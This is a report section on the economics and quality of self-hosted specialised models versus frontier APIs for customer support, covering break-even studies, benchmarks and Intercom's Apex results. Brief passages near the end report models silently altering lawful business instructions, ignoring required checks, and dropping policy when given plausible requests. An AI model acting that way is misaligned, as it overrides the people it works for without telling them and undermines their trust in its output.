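Total parameter count was a poor guide to cost. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and at full load with 8-bit compression it cost $0.21 per million output tokens, against $0.24 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which uses all of them. Qwen3-30B was also cheaper on older A100 chips. This is one pair of models and a small difference, but it suggests that a company should check how many parameters each model uses per token before assuming the smaller one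 is cheaper to serve.

### How much traffic is enough

Patil found that Mixtral became cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at roughly 1.5 to 2 requests a second. The two smaller models each ran on one H100 and broke even at less than one request a second, but that rate is outside the range tested and assumes that another customer pays for the machine's second chip. A company that must rent both chips pays twice as much per token, so it needs a higher request rate to break even.

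Patil compared Mixtral with the APIs using only their output prices, $12 and $15 per million tokens, and expected that including input fees would make the APIs look cheaper. But those fees should be included, because the cost of the rented machine already covers reading the prompts. With two input tokens for each output token, Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $16 per million output tokens and Sonnet 4.6 costs $21, so Mixtral is already slightly cheaper at one request a second.

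The comparison comes out very differently with Luna, which costs $0.70 per million output tokens at the same mix of input and output. Uncompressed Mixtral costs $0.87 even at full load, so it is more expensive than Luna at any level of traffic. Compressed to 8 bits, Mixtral costs $0.52 at full load, but only with waits of several seconds. One of the smaller models can match Luna's price if a single H100, at $6.98 an hour, generates about 2,770 tokens a second. That is 11 replies a second, day and night, or about 935,000 a day. Patil estimates that reserving chips in advance costs 30% to 70% of the on-demand price, which would lower the break-even rate to between three and eight replies a second, still more than most support desks handle overnight.

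Self-hosting can be an even worse fit for work with less traffic. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) simulated the teams that investigate security alerts in large companies. Their standard case has 1,000 alerts a day, of which about 208 are real incidents that reach a human analyst. A company that hosts its own model has to rent enough chips to hold it around the clock, however few incidents arrive. They found that at typical alert volumes the chips cost more than the analysts' time they saved. Their formula ignores batching (working on many replies at once), so it overstates the number of chips a busy team would need. Most of the API set-ups they simulated also lost money, and the model's accuracy affected the result more than its price.

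### Small firms on gaming cards

Knoop and Holtmann focused on small and medium-sized firms, as Pan and colleagues did, but measured speeds directly. They rented three Nvidia gaming cards, priced at $500, $900 and $2,000, and ran four open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on them. They tested 79 configurations, covering short chat requests, long prompts filled with retrieved documents, and several specialised versions of one model sharing a card.

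The paper's calculation for the RTX 5090 assumed 30 million tokens a day, half input and half output. The card paid for itself in 59 days against GPT-5 mini, 292 days against the cheaper GPT-5 nano, and 4 days against Claude Opus 4.5. The abstract states that break-even takes "under four months", which is true against GPT-5 mini but not GPT-5 nano. The cheapest card, the $500 RTX 5060 Ti, paid for itself in 73 days against nano, but only because it costs a quarter as much as the 5090 and the calculation assumed the same 30 million tokens a day for every card. In the speed tests, it also produced more tokens per dollar than the 5090 on short requests.

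Long prompts slow the cards down sharply. With prompts and replies of about 256 tokens, the 5090 running Qwen3-8B generated 6,894 tokens a second. With prompts of 8,192 tokens it generated 411, and with 32,768 it generated 94. The cards differed even more in waiting time. With 8,192-token prompts, a user waited under half a second for the first word on the 5090 and almost ten seconds on the $500 card, so the cheaper card suits overnight batches better than live customer chat.

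Like Pan and colleagues, Knoop and Holtmann left out the cost of staff and the rest of the computer. They also used list prices for the graphics cards, though shop prices can be higher, and counted only the electricity the cards themselves draw.

### One programmer, two ways to pay for the same machine

Peng and colleagues at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, compared a month of coding with an API against a month of coding with models run on the company's own chips. A single developer, the paper's first author, spent 28 days using Claude Opus through Anthropic's Claude Code, then 28 days on the same codebase using GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, open-weight models from the Chinese lab Zhipu. Both GLM models are large. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and needs four of Nvidia's B200 chips even when compressed to about 4 bits per parameter.

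The Claude bill came to $8,785. It would have been $77,059 without the discount for cached input, which made up 99.3% of all input. Peng and colleagues priced self-hosting at the market rental rate of $16 an hour for all four chips. Reserving the machine for the full 28 days would cost the developer $10,752, which is 22% more than Claude. If he paid for only 160 hours, one employee's working month, and his colleagues paid for the rest, it would cost him $2,560, which is 71% less than Claude.

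Peng and colleagues then added $893 for power, staff and space, and counted 15 minutes of the developer's time as a cost for every change that repaired an earlier one. He made 275 such repairs with GLM and 113 with Claude. The totals were $5,859 for the shared machine, $9,774 for Claude and $14,051 for the reserved machine. The shared machine remains the cheapest option until the company charges about 405 of the 672 hours to this developer. A discount of about 45% on Claude's list price would also make Claude as cheap as the shared machine.

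The study leaves out a cheaper option, GLM-5.2's hosted API, which costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The GLM month in the study used about 900 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens, so the API would have cost about $1,283 without any caching discount, half the cost of the shared machine. Most of Pegatron's saving therefore came from using a cheaper model that processed far fewer tokens, since Claude Code used seventeen times as many for a similar amount of code. The company paid extra to run GLM on its own chips and keep its code inside its network.

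The repair counts are weak evidence about the two models because the study had only one developer, who knew what it was testing, and the tasks differed each month. The rental cost calculation doesn't depend on these counts.

### Airbnb's estimate

Zhao and colleagues report by far the largest gap, for Airbnb's support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month. A fine-tuned Qwen3-235B decides what to do, such as looking up a booking or passing the guest to a person, and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the reply. They estimate that running both models on Airbnb's own hardware costs roughly $200,000 a year, compared with $6 million through a proprietary API. They describe these as internal order-of-magnitude estimates, and the $200,000 excludes engineers, on-call staff and the cost of developing the models.

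The paper gives enough information to check the $6 million figure. It puts annual volume on the order of 10 million turns, each with up to three calls to the planning model. If the call to the writing model is about the same size, each turn uses at most four calls of 8,200 tokens, for a total of 328 billion tokens a year. Six million dollars would then be about $18 per million tokens, almost all of them input. GPT-6 Astra, which charges $10 per million input tokens, would cost $3.6 million. Either Airbnb compared its costs with one of the most expensive APIs, or the real number of turns is several times 10 million. The second explanation is plausible because millions of conversations a month add up to more than 10 million a year.

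The thirtyfold saving depends on which API is used for comparison. Luna would cost about $36,000 for 10 million turns and $180,000 for 50 million, both less than the $200,000 that Airbnb estimates for its own hardware, excluding engineers' pay. However, Luna may not do the job as well, and Airbnb also wanted to train the models on its own policies and control their speed.

Zhao and colleagues argue that labour costs would not close a gap of more than ten to one. The gap stays above ten to one only if the self-hosted total is under $600,000, which leaves $400,000 for people. That pays for about two employees at $100 an hour, the rate including benefits that Casoria and colleagues use for a senior security analyst in the United States. The hardware bill was low partly because of skilled work by Airbnb's engineers, who changed how the planning model was split across chips and how the software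 scheduled requests. These changes cut the number of chips by about a third and the 90th-percentile response time from 3.9 seconds to 2.2.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | Self-hosted model | Traffic | Result | API in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen3-30B on one $2,000 card | 114 million tokens a month | Break-even in 2.5 months | GPT-5 |
| Knoop and Holtmann | Qwen3-8B on one $2,000 card | 30 million tokens a day | Break-even in 59 or 292 days | GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano |
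| Peng and colleagues | GLM-5.1 and 5.2 on four B200s | One developer for 28 days | $2,560 or $10,752, against $8,785 | Claude Opus, with caching |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two large Qwen models | About 10 million turns a year | $200,000 a year, against $6 million | Unnamed |

Much of the disagreement comes from the API used for comparison, shown in the last column. In Knoop and Holtmann's study, the same card with the same traffic takes 73 times as long to pay off against GPT-5 nano as against Claude Opus 4.5. The studies that report the largest savings compare an open model with an expensive API, so their results don't apply to a company that would otherwise have used a cheap one.

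Most of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from how much traffic they assume. Compared with paying for Luna, a 5090 takes six years to break even under Pan and colleagues' formula, but about seven and a half months under Knoop and Holtmann's method. Knoop and Holtmann assume eight times as many tokens, which the card can handle because it answers many requests at once. The 180 tokens a second in Pan and colleagues' example is closer to the speed of a card serving one person at a time. Their example therefore underestimates the card's capacity and overestimates how much of it a small firm will use. Their small firm needs fewer than 10 million tokens a month, while Knoop and Holtmann's "small team or department" uses three times that in a day.

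Peng and colleagues show that someone has to pay for the time a machine sits idle. A small firm running a model for one support inbox pays for all of it, while a large company can spread the cost over many teams. A model host such as Together AI can spread it over many customers, which is why renting an open-weight model by the token often costs less than running it yourself.

A company that buys a card also fixes its costs while API prices keep changing. A small firm that bought the $2,000 card in September 2025 to replace 10 million GPT-5 tokens a month would have saved about $830 by September 2026. If Luna can do the same work, the card now saves a little over $2 a month, and recovering the remaining $1,170 would take another forty years. A firm that used 114 million tokens a month would have recovered the full $2,000 before the end of 2025.

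## Controlled tests: small specialised models against frontier models

A small model saves money only if it does the work well enough, and most of the cost calculations assumed that it does. Researchers can check by giving several models the same tasks and scoring their answers by the same rules. In most of these tests, the small model has had extra training on the task, while the frontier model gets only written instructions. Many companies face roughly that choice, since they can rent a frontier model today but would have to train a specialist. But when the small model wins, the result shows the value of its training rather than its size, because the large model might have done even better with the same training.

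### Making a specialist

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Belcak and colleagues, sets out a six-step procedure for moving an agent's work from a large model to small ones. Suppose the furniture shop already uses a frontier model to sort its incoming messages. The model receives each message with a list of 40 categories and returns one, such as "damaged on delivery" or "disputed charge", which the help-desk software uses to put the ticket in the right queue.

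The shop begins by logging these calls. For each ticket it stores the prompt, the label returned, any calls to other software and, if speed matters, the response time. Belcak and colleagues recommend encrypting the logs, limiting who can read them and removing anything that shows where a record came from. They log only calls whose output goes to a program, not to a person. Sorting tickets qualifies because only the help desk reads the label.

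A shop with 10,000 conversations a month would need one to ten months to collect the recommended 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The next step is to clean the data. Automated tools can find and mask names, addresses and card numbers. The shop should also correct wrong labels, since the small model will learn the frontier model's mistakes too. Tickets that staff moved to a different queue are a good place to look for these errors.

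The shop then uses clustering software to group similar logged requests without anyone naming the groups in advance. The sorting prompt might turn out to cover two jobs, choosing a category and picking out the order number, and the shop could train a separate model for each.

The fourth step is to choose a base model by its general ability, results on relevant tests, licence and memory needs. These criteria do not predict very well how much a model will gain from training. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) used reward-based training to teach four small models to use software tools, with the same number of steps for each. It then tested them on BFCL Multi-Turn, which measures how well a model calls functions over several turns of a conversation. Qwen3-4B gained 10.2 points, Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.7, Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B gained 0.1. The shop would do better to train two or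 three candidates on part of its data and compare them than to pick one from a leaderboard.

The fifth step is training. The shop can adjust all of the model's parameters or, as Harvey did, add a small set and train only those, which takes less memory. It can also use distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the frontier model's outputs. It should keep some tickets out of training and use them to test the model.

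Finally, the shop repeats the process. If it starts selling garden furniture, customers will write about rust and rotting cushions, which the old examples won't cover. The shop collects new logs and retrains both the sorter and the router, the component that selects a model for each request.

### Sorting tickets and checking invoices

Oumi, which sells a platform for training small models, has tested almost exactly this job. *Building Customer Support with a sub-1B Small Language Model* (Webb and Arman, 2026) used Banking77, a public collection of about 13,000 questions from bank customers, each with one of 77 labels. After 68 minutes of training, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the right label for 88.8% of the test questions, against 82.5% for GPT-5.4, 81.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. It cost about one cent per thousand questions, compared with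 $1.08 for GPT-5.4 and $2.13 for Opus.

The frontier models had no extra training, but Webb and Arman tried giving the Claude models worked examples in the prompt. Opus rose only to 82.5%, Sonnet 4.6 stayed near 80.5%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 seemed to get slightly worse. The specialist probably won because it had been trained on thousands of labelled questions. With 77 categories, many of them similar, a model has to learn where the labellers drew the lines, and a few examples cannot teach it that.

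The post is careless enough that an outsider should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of the gap. It gives the lead over Opus as 8.4 points, but the scores it reports differ by 7.5. A newsletter from Oumi (2026) swaps the two leads, giving 8.4 points over GPT-5.4 and 6.3 over Opus. The post also includes "finetune Qwen3.5 on the test set" as a sample instruction to Oumi's software, which would mean testing the model on questions it had already seen. This is probably a wording mistake, since Webb and Arman uploaded a separate training file.

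Oumi also published a case study of DMG, a customer that checks invoices from plumbers, electricians and other contractors. Training raised a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 72% to 99% on checks for validity and from 52% to 91% on checks for appropriateness. GPT-5.2 scored 93% and 85%, and Kimi K2 scored 95% and 87%. Oumi wants to sell this kind of training and chose which customer to write about, so the case shows that a tiny model can outperform larger ones on such a task, but not how often this happens.

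### Answering customers

Small models do less well when they have to write the reply. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) compares three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Virtuoso-Large, with several small models trained to answer support questions from a summary of the conversation so far.

The best of the small models outscored the commercial models on most automatic measures. On ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.370 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.304. But human graders and an AI grader both gave the commercial models higher marks overall. In the middle of a conversation, the small models' ratings ranged from 4.02 to 4.10, close to Gemini's 4.18 and well below GPT-4.1's 4.63. Training on reference answers teaches a model to write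 like them, which raises its score on measures of shared wording whether or not the customer gets better help.

Measures of shared wording can also make a good specialised model look useless. Platt and Nayak (2025), in *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models*, trained a model to answer questions about ship movements. It scored 0.09% on BLEU, another measure of shared wording, but when the researchers checked its answers by hand, 75% of its facts were correct. Its answers were about nine times as long as the reference answers, so the wording rarely matched.

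### The 261-fold saving

Platt and Nayak also made one of the largest claims of savings from a specialised model, a 261-fold reduction in cost compared with GPT-4o. Ships broadcast their position and course several times a minute, and Platt and Nayak started from 3.2 billion records of these broadcasts from American waters in 2024. They had GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini turn samples of the data into 21,543 questions with answers. A typical question asks which ships near the Port of Los Angeles changed course sharply in the past hour. The questions come with an average of nearly 74,000 tokens of ship data each.

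Qwen2.5-7B was trained on these questions for 12 hours on one H100 chip. Two other base models had already failed. Magistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, memorised patterns without understanding them, and Llama 3.1 8B invented ship positions. The Qwen model got 75 of 100 answers right when marked by hand, and 354 of 500 when marked by software. An answer counted as right if all its numbers came within 10% of the reference.

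The paper describes this accuracy as similar to that of larger models, but it gives no score for GPT-4o on the same questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini also wrote the reference answers, so the 75% partly measures agreement with the model's teacher models. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a company would lose accuracy by switching from GPT-4o to the smaller model.

The saving has also shrunk. The paper estimates that answering 10,000 questions a day would cost $2.19 million a year with GPT-4o and $8,400 with the specialised model. GPT-6 Luna would process the same workload, about 269 billion tokens a year, for about $28,000, a little over three times the specialised model's cost. The $8,400 estimate is also low because it assumes an H100 costs 96 cents an hour. At the $6.98 an hour that Patil paid for each chip, a year would cost about $61,000, more than twice Luna's bill. It is unknown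 whether Luna could answer the questions, but a company starting this project now would have good reason to try it first.

### Support tasks that use software tools

Many support requests need an action as well as an answer, such as checking a booking against the airline's rules and changing the flight. Sierra, a company that sells support agents, created tau-bench to test how well models handle such requests. One model plays the customer and the model under test plays the agent, which has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a mock database. The agent passes if the database ends in the correct state. The second version, tau2-bench, added a telecom setting in which the customer also has to act, for example by changing a phone's settings as the agent directs.

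*MUA-RL* (2025) used rewards to train open models in simulated conversations of this kind. The 32-billion-parameter model roughly matched GPT-4.1 on retail and airline tasks and beat GPT-4o and the much larger Qwen3-235B. On the harder telecom tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version completed 33.4%, ahead of GPT-4o at 24.1% but behind GPT-4.1 at 38.9%. An earlier stage of the training had improved the models on retail and airline tasks but made them worse on telecom, so a company that trains a model on its common requests should check that the model hasn't become worse at others.

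*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports a more striking result, in which a trained model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-4.1 (49.4%) and GPT-4o (42.8%) on airline tasks. The researchers call it about 50 times smaller than those models, although OpenAI has not published their sizes. However, the model had already scored 63.8% before they trained it. It was a Qwen3.5 model, much newer than GPT-4.1, so most of its lead came from a year of general progress in small models. A refinement to the reward then added 2.9 points, or about six of the 200 test conversations, which could easily be luck. The training and test tasks also came from two versions of the same airline setting, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle another company's rules.

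Small models start further behind when an agent has a large collection of tools. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), untrained small models scored between 2 and 3 for task completion on MCPBench, against 4.38 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open-weight model. Reinforcement learning brought the small models close to that level, but a more structured way of working was not enough by itself. Kimi's score fell to 3.62 when it saw only restricted descriptions of the tools, a format it had not trained on. A test can therefore favour a specialist by using the format the specialist was trained on.

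Without such training, size still matters a lot. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' tool use in realistic settings, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b roughly matched GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored less than half as high as gpt-oss-120b on every measure where either model scored above zero.

### Cheap general models and company policy

A specialist also has to beat the cheap general models that a company could rent without training anything. Adelante's *SupportAgentBench* (2026) ran 24 models through 162 conversations as support agents for online shops. GPT-5.5 had the best results overall, but the cheapest models matched the most expensive at knowing when to pass a customer to a person and at refusing forbidden actions. The models that failed on safety had believed a customer's claim without checking it.

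The test is small, however. Only 24 of the conversations needed a person, and only 18 included an attempt to trick the agent. Adelante treats a difference of one or two unsafe actions as noise, so the cheap models could be somewhat worse without the test detecting it.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) used a larger set of 555 tasks in which an agent talks to a user and changes customer records. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check, including whether it took the right steps in the right order and left protected records alone. Sixteen systems succeeded on between 64% and 84% of tasks. The best ones had similar scores but very different costs, so a company could pay much more and gain very little. Their reliability also varied by business area. Salesforce, which sells customer-record software and agents, hosts the benchmark's code.

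The software around the model can matter as much as the model. *Beyond IVR* compared two agent designs in 703 support conversations across three areas of business. One design put all the instructions into a single fixed prompt. The other controlled the policy outside the model and changed the prompt as the conversation went on. With this second design, GPT-4o mini followed the policy better than some more capable models. The improvement required no model training, so it is one of the cheaper things for a company to try.

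### When cheaper tokens cost more

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive on long jobs, because a weaker model may need more tokens to finish. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 957 cases from scientific software projects in which a programmer made slow code run faster. Agents received the slow code and a description of the problem, and could change any file. The paper compares each agent's speed-up with the human expert's, over hundreds of timed operations per task. On a subset of 108 tasks, it tested seven combinations of model and agent program, using GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen 3 Coder in two agent programs. All seven did worse than the experts.

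When the researchers took cost into account, the more expensive models ranked best. They attribute this partly to token use, since the less capable models often used more tokens, and the open-weight models in particular reasoned at greater length. For example, a model that costs a fifth as much per token but uses six times as many tokens costs more overall.

Unless the ranking procedure corrects for it, the way costs are included favours expensive models, which weakens the ranking as evidence. Sehgal and colleagues divide each agent's advantage over the expert by its cost, and every agent's average advantage was negative. If two agents both fall short of the expert by 0.04, and one costs $1 and the other $10, their scores are −0.04 and −0.004, so the more expensive agent ranks higher for the same performance. In the ranking without costs, Qwen 3 Coder came second of the seven, ahead of both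 GPT-5 combinations.

The point about tokens holds without the formula, but not in every case. Peng and colleagues saw the opposite at Pegatron, where Claude Code used far more tokens than the open-weight GLM models. A company choosing a model for long jobs therefore has to compare the cost per finished task, including failed attempts.

### Vendors' own launches

Salesforce was one of two support-software companies that launched specialised models in December 2026. Its SOV-Omni-1-Mini, which Salesforce Sovereign Intelligence lists as an English model for real-time voice agents, scored 44.9% on a voice-agent test. It ranked first among open-weight models and twelfth overall, behind eleven closed models. A company that can't send customer recordings to an outside server might still choose it, since none of those eleven can be downloaded.

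Decagon, like Fin, runs its support agents on a chain of specialised models. It describes separate models that detect when a caller has finished speaking, carry out procedures and catch invented facts. Decagon's *The Resource Hub* lists the 3 December launch of Arcus, "a new frontier model for customer conversations", together with a test called adherence-bench. Nine days earlier, the company had launched a model called Decibel with a test called AudioDecisionBench. A company that releases a model and a test together chooses which skills the test measures and can train the model on them. A high score for Arcus on adherence-bench would become useful evidence once competitors and customers had run other models on the test themselves.

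### Where specialists win and lose

The direct comparisons follow a pattern if they are put in order of how much the model has to do.

| Job | Specialist | Frontier model without extra training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 77 labels | 88.8% (0.8 billion parameters) | 82.5% (GPT-5.4) | Webb and Arman |
| Check an invoice for validity | 99% (0.6 billion) | 93% (GPT-5.2) | Oumi |
| Write a support answer | Rated 4.02 to 4.10 in mid-conversation | Rated 4.63 (GPT-4.1) | *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* |
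| Solve a telecom problem with the customer | 33.4% (14 billion) | 38.9% (GPT-4.1) | *MUA-RL* |

The specialised models beat the frontier models on the two short tasks and lost to them on the two long ones. Both wins come from Oumi, so an independent test of sorting or checking would make the pattern more convincing. The pattern does make sense, though, because when a model only has to choose a label, a company can collect thousands of examples, mark each answer right or wrong, and retrain until errors are rare. In a twenty-step task, an early mistake spoils the later steps, and the training data can cover only a small part of what might happen.

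Rare cases are a weakness for the same reason. Platt and Nayak warn that criminals may disguise a ship's movements in ways the training data never captured, and they recommend keeping human analysts for high-stakes work. They also say that the model may not work outside American waters and needs retraining every year as routes and regulations change. The furniture shop's model could face a similar problem with a customer whose sofa arrived with someone else's medicine inside it, whereas a frontier model has at least been trained on text about many strange situations.

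A specialist can also become outdated when policy changes. If the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, a model trained on thousands of past replies may keep offering 30. The shop can avoid this by keeping the policy in the prompt and training the model only to apply it, but then the model has to follow what it reads. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) tests this skill on 65 office tasks, each governed by a company manual of 20 to 124 pages. The rules differ between tasks, so learning one manual doesn't help. The best of 30 model set-ups passed 36.2% of attempts, and most of the frontier ones passed fewer than a quarter. Some agents ran a required check and then ignored the result, and some dropped the policy when someone in the simulated company made a plausible request.

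Frontier models are not a safe choice for policy work either, and the most capable models do not always follow instructions most closely. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the two sides had already negotiated, and measured how often each model weakened or altered the instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The difference was largest in legal, personnel, healthcare and financial work. AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells its own models to businesses. In some of these cases, a company's lawyer might have welcomed the change if the model had pointed it out. A shop that wants its refund terms quoted exactly would still have to check for unmentioned changes before letting Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 write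 to customers.

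## Measurements from live customer support

A benchmark ends once a program has checked the model's reply, so it can't show whether a real customer would misunderstand the reply, give up, or write again three days later. Support companies therefore also measure their models on live traffic. Intercom and Decagon have published their figures and use them to sell their products. University researchers ran a separate experiment with Alibaba, which gives some idea of what the vendors' figures leave out.

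### Why support was an early market

McCabe counts customer service, along with coding and perhaps law, among the two or three areas where generative AI has already made a large commercial difference. One reason is the volume of customer conversations. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, had about 38,000 support workers in 2024 and took up to a million chats a day during big sales. By March 2026, Fin was resolving almost two million conversations a week, according to its launch post for Apex.

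Many customer questions repeat. Taobao's workers follow decision trees that give the reply and action for each common problem, and a model can learn from thousands of examples of the same case. But a rule-based chatbot already handled Taobao's simplest questions, and Alibaba classed only 5.8% of the remaining chats as standard enough for its new AI agent.

A support desk can also measure an AI agent's results by counting the conversations in which no person had to step in. Intercom says this count lets its clients compare the cost of an AI agent with the cost of staff.

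Speed matters because the customer is waiting. In an essay on model speed, Fin argued that existing models could already solve most support problems given unlimited time, and that the remaining work was to reach the same quality faster. This claim looks optimistic for companies with long rulebooks, since the best set-up in the *HANDBOOK.md* test passed barely a third of its attempts.

### From GPT to Claude to Apex

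OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025) reports that Intercom began experimenting within hours of GPT-3.5's release and launched Fin four months later, when GPT-4 became available. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that the company waited because earlier models often ignored the instruction to answer only from a client's help articles and made things up. GPT-4 followed the instruction well enough to use with customers.

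At first Intercom chose not to train its own answering model. Reid's team tried fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on live traffic, but better instructions for the standard models helped more, and a much better frontier model seemed to arrive every few months. The team later moved the main answering step from GPT to Claude Sonnet after comparing the two on several million interactions. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* reports an average resolution rate of 51% for Fin on Claude.

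Reid gave two reasons for changing his mind. Models had become good enough at answering from help articles that a smarter model no longer helped much, and Intercom wanted finer control over behaviour such as when to bring in a person. Long prompts give poor control because teams keep adding special cases to fix errors, and once there are fifty, changing one can break others. Post-training puts the same rules into the model's parameters, so the team can shorten the prompt.

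The other reason was cost. Before Fin searches the help articles, a model rewrites the customer's question as a short summary. Reid recalled, without being sure of the figure, that this step had cost about $250,000 a month on models such as GPT-4.1. Intercom trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace them, which saved almost all of that money.

Apex brought the same approach to the main answering step in March 2026. Reid had described the company's reward-based training a month earlier. Intercom built a separate model to predict whether an answer will resolve the customer's question, and the training software rewards answers that this model rates highly. The software also scores length and formatting, and uses other open-weight models as judges. Intercom prefers to test the untrained model on live traffic first, with carefully written instructions, to see how close it already comes.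 It then tests the trained model on live traffic too.

### What two points are worth

In the launch figures VentureBeat reported, Apex resolved 73.1% of conversations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Apex responded in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model, and produced 65% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than Sonnet 4.6. Intercom put Apex's running cost at about a fifth of the cost of using a frontier model directly.

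The two-point lead can look small or large depending on how a company describes it. Fin's page for developers gives it as a "2.8% higher resolution rate", which is the relative increase from 71.1% to 73.1%. A support manager may care more about the share of conversations left for staff, which fell from 28.9% to 26.9%, a reduction of about 7%. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month would pass 200 fewer to its staff and pay Intercom $198 more.

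A rise of two percentage points in the resolution rate would also bring Intercom roughly $3 million a year, on top of revenue that McCabe put at nearly $100 million. At the 67% average rate that VentureBeat reported, two million resolutions a week implies about three million conversations. Two more points would add 60,000 resolutions a week at $0.99 each. Intercom also keeps the saving on computing costs, because it left its clients' price unchanged.

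McCabe's most striking example was a large gaming client whose resolution rate rose "overnight" from 68% to 75%, which reduced the unresolved share by 22%. He chose this client, so its gain may not be typical, and the word "overnight" suggests that he compared the days before and after the switch. That is weaker evidence than a test in which both models answer customers in the same week, because a game company's questions can change quickly, for example when an update breaks something.

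Reid said Fin's resolution rate had climbed from about 30% at launch (VentureBeat says 23%) to nearly 70% before Apex, and that the vast majority of the rise came from the software around the answering model, which finds, ranks and summarises information. For the ranking step, Intercom trained its own re-ranker, which orders the retrieved help articles by usefulness. It beat the commercial re-ranker from Cohere that Fin had been using. A company that builds a support agent may therefore gain more from better search than from a better answering model.

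### How Intercom compares models

Intercom wrote that Apex had beaten every frontier model in "production tests over the last 6 months". That announcement, the launch post and VentureBeat's article all omit the share of traffic each model received and the number of conversations behind the 73.1%. Intercom's usual method is better documented, by Reid and in *Slower Feels Smarter* (Tabacof, 2025), an account of an experiment by one of the company's machine-learning scientists.

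Intercom runs A/B tests that randomly assign each new conversation to one version of Fin. The team compares dozens of measures, including the resolution rate, satisfaction scores, delay, errors and cost, and checks that the random assignment worked. Reid said the company cares about differences as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

If Intercom followed this method, the Apex result is unlikely to be due to chance. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a test needs about 8,000 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap. Fin receives that many in under half an hour. Detecting a gap of a tenth of a point takes more than three million conversations per model, which fits Reid's account of the test between GPT and Claude.

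Tabacof's experiment showed that delay can distort a comparison. Intercom added no delay to 90% of conversations and 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds to the rest, with only 1% getting the longest delay. The resolution rate rose by up to two points as the delay grew. Most of the increase came from customers who left without asking for more help, as the team had expected. But the share of customers confirming that Fin had helped also rose slightly, by about 0.4 points, and negative feedback did not increase. Two further experiments had similar results.

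Tabacof's explanation is that people value an answer more when it seems to have taken effort, and some clients had complained that Fin's emails arrived suspiciously fast. Some of the feedback may have a simpler cause, since a customer who leaves during the wait can't click "no". Intercom made Fin faster anyway, reasoning that its clients want their customers to have the best experience. In tests of faster models, it also began including a third group that gets the new model slowed to the old one's speed.

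A slow frontier model therefore benefits slightly from being slow. Apex was faster, so this effect would have reduced its lead, though 0.6 seconds is far less than any delay in the experiment.

Intercom's training method is more likely to favour Apex. Intercom trained Apex to score well with a model that predicts resolutions and then reported resolutions, while GPT-5.4 and Claude had only instructions. The hallucination figure has a similar weakness if it comes from Intercom's standard offline test. Reid said that the company adds to that test every hallucination a client reports, so it contains many questions on which the models Fin used at the time, including Claude, hallucinated. A random sample of questions might show a smaller gap.

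Fin has the same commercial interest in the results it reports for later versions. It says Apex 2.0, which has a stronger base model and new training data, produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations. Only a minority of resolutions are confirmed, so by Reid's figures the 8.6% amounts to about two more confirmed resolutions per hundred conversations. Apex for Procedures, a separate model for multi-step tasks such as refunds, produced 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, which Fin describes as the best frontier model it tested for this work, without naming the others.

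The voice model's results are the hardest to interpret. Fin advertises that Fin Voice 2, which runs on a lighter model called Apex Flash, has a 24.5% higher resolution rate and responds 0.43 seconds faster. According to Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model*, the comparison is with the whole previous product, Fin Voice 1. Fin made more than twenty other changes in the same release, so the model may account for only part of the improvement.

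### What counts as resolved

These comparisons all depend on how Intercom defines a resolved conversation. Its help page counts a resolution as confirmed when the customer replies with something like "that helped", and as assumed when Fin gives an answer and the customer leaves without asking for more help. Reid estimated that there are about 30% to 40% as many confirmed resolutions as assumed ones, so in roughly three-quarters of resolved conversations the customer never said whether the answer worked.

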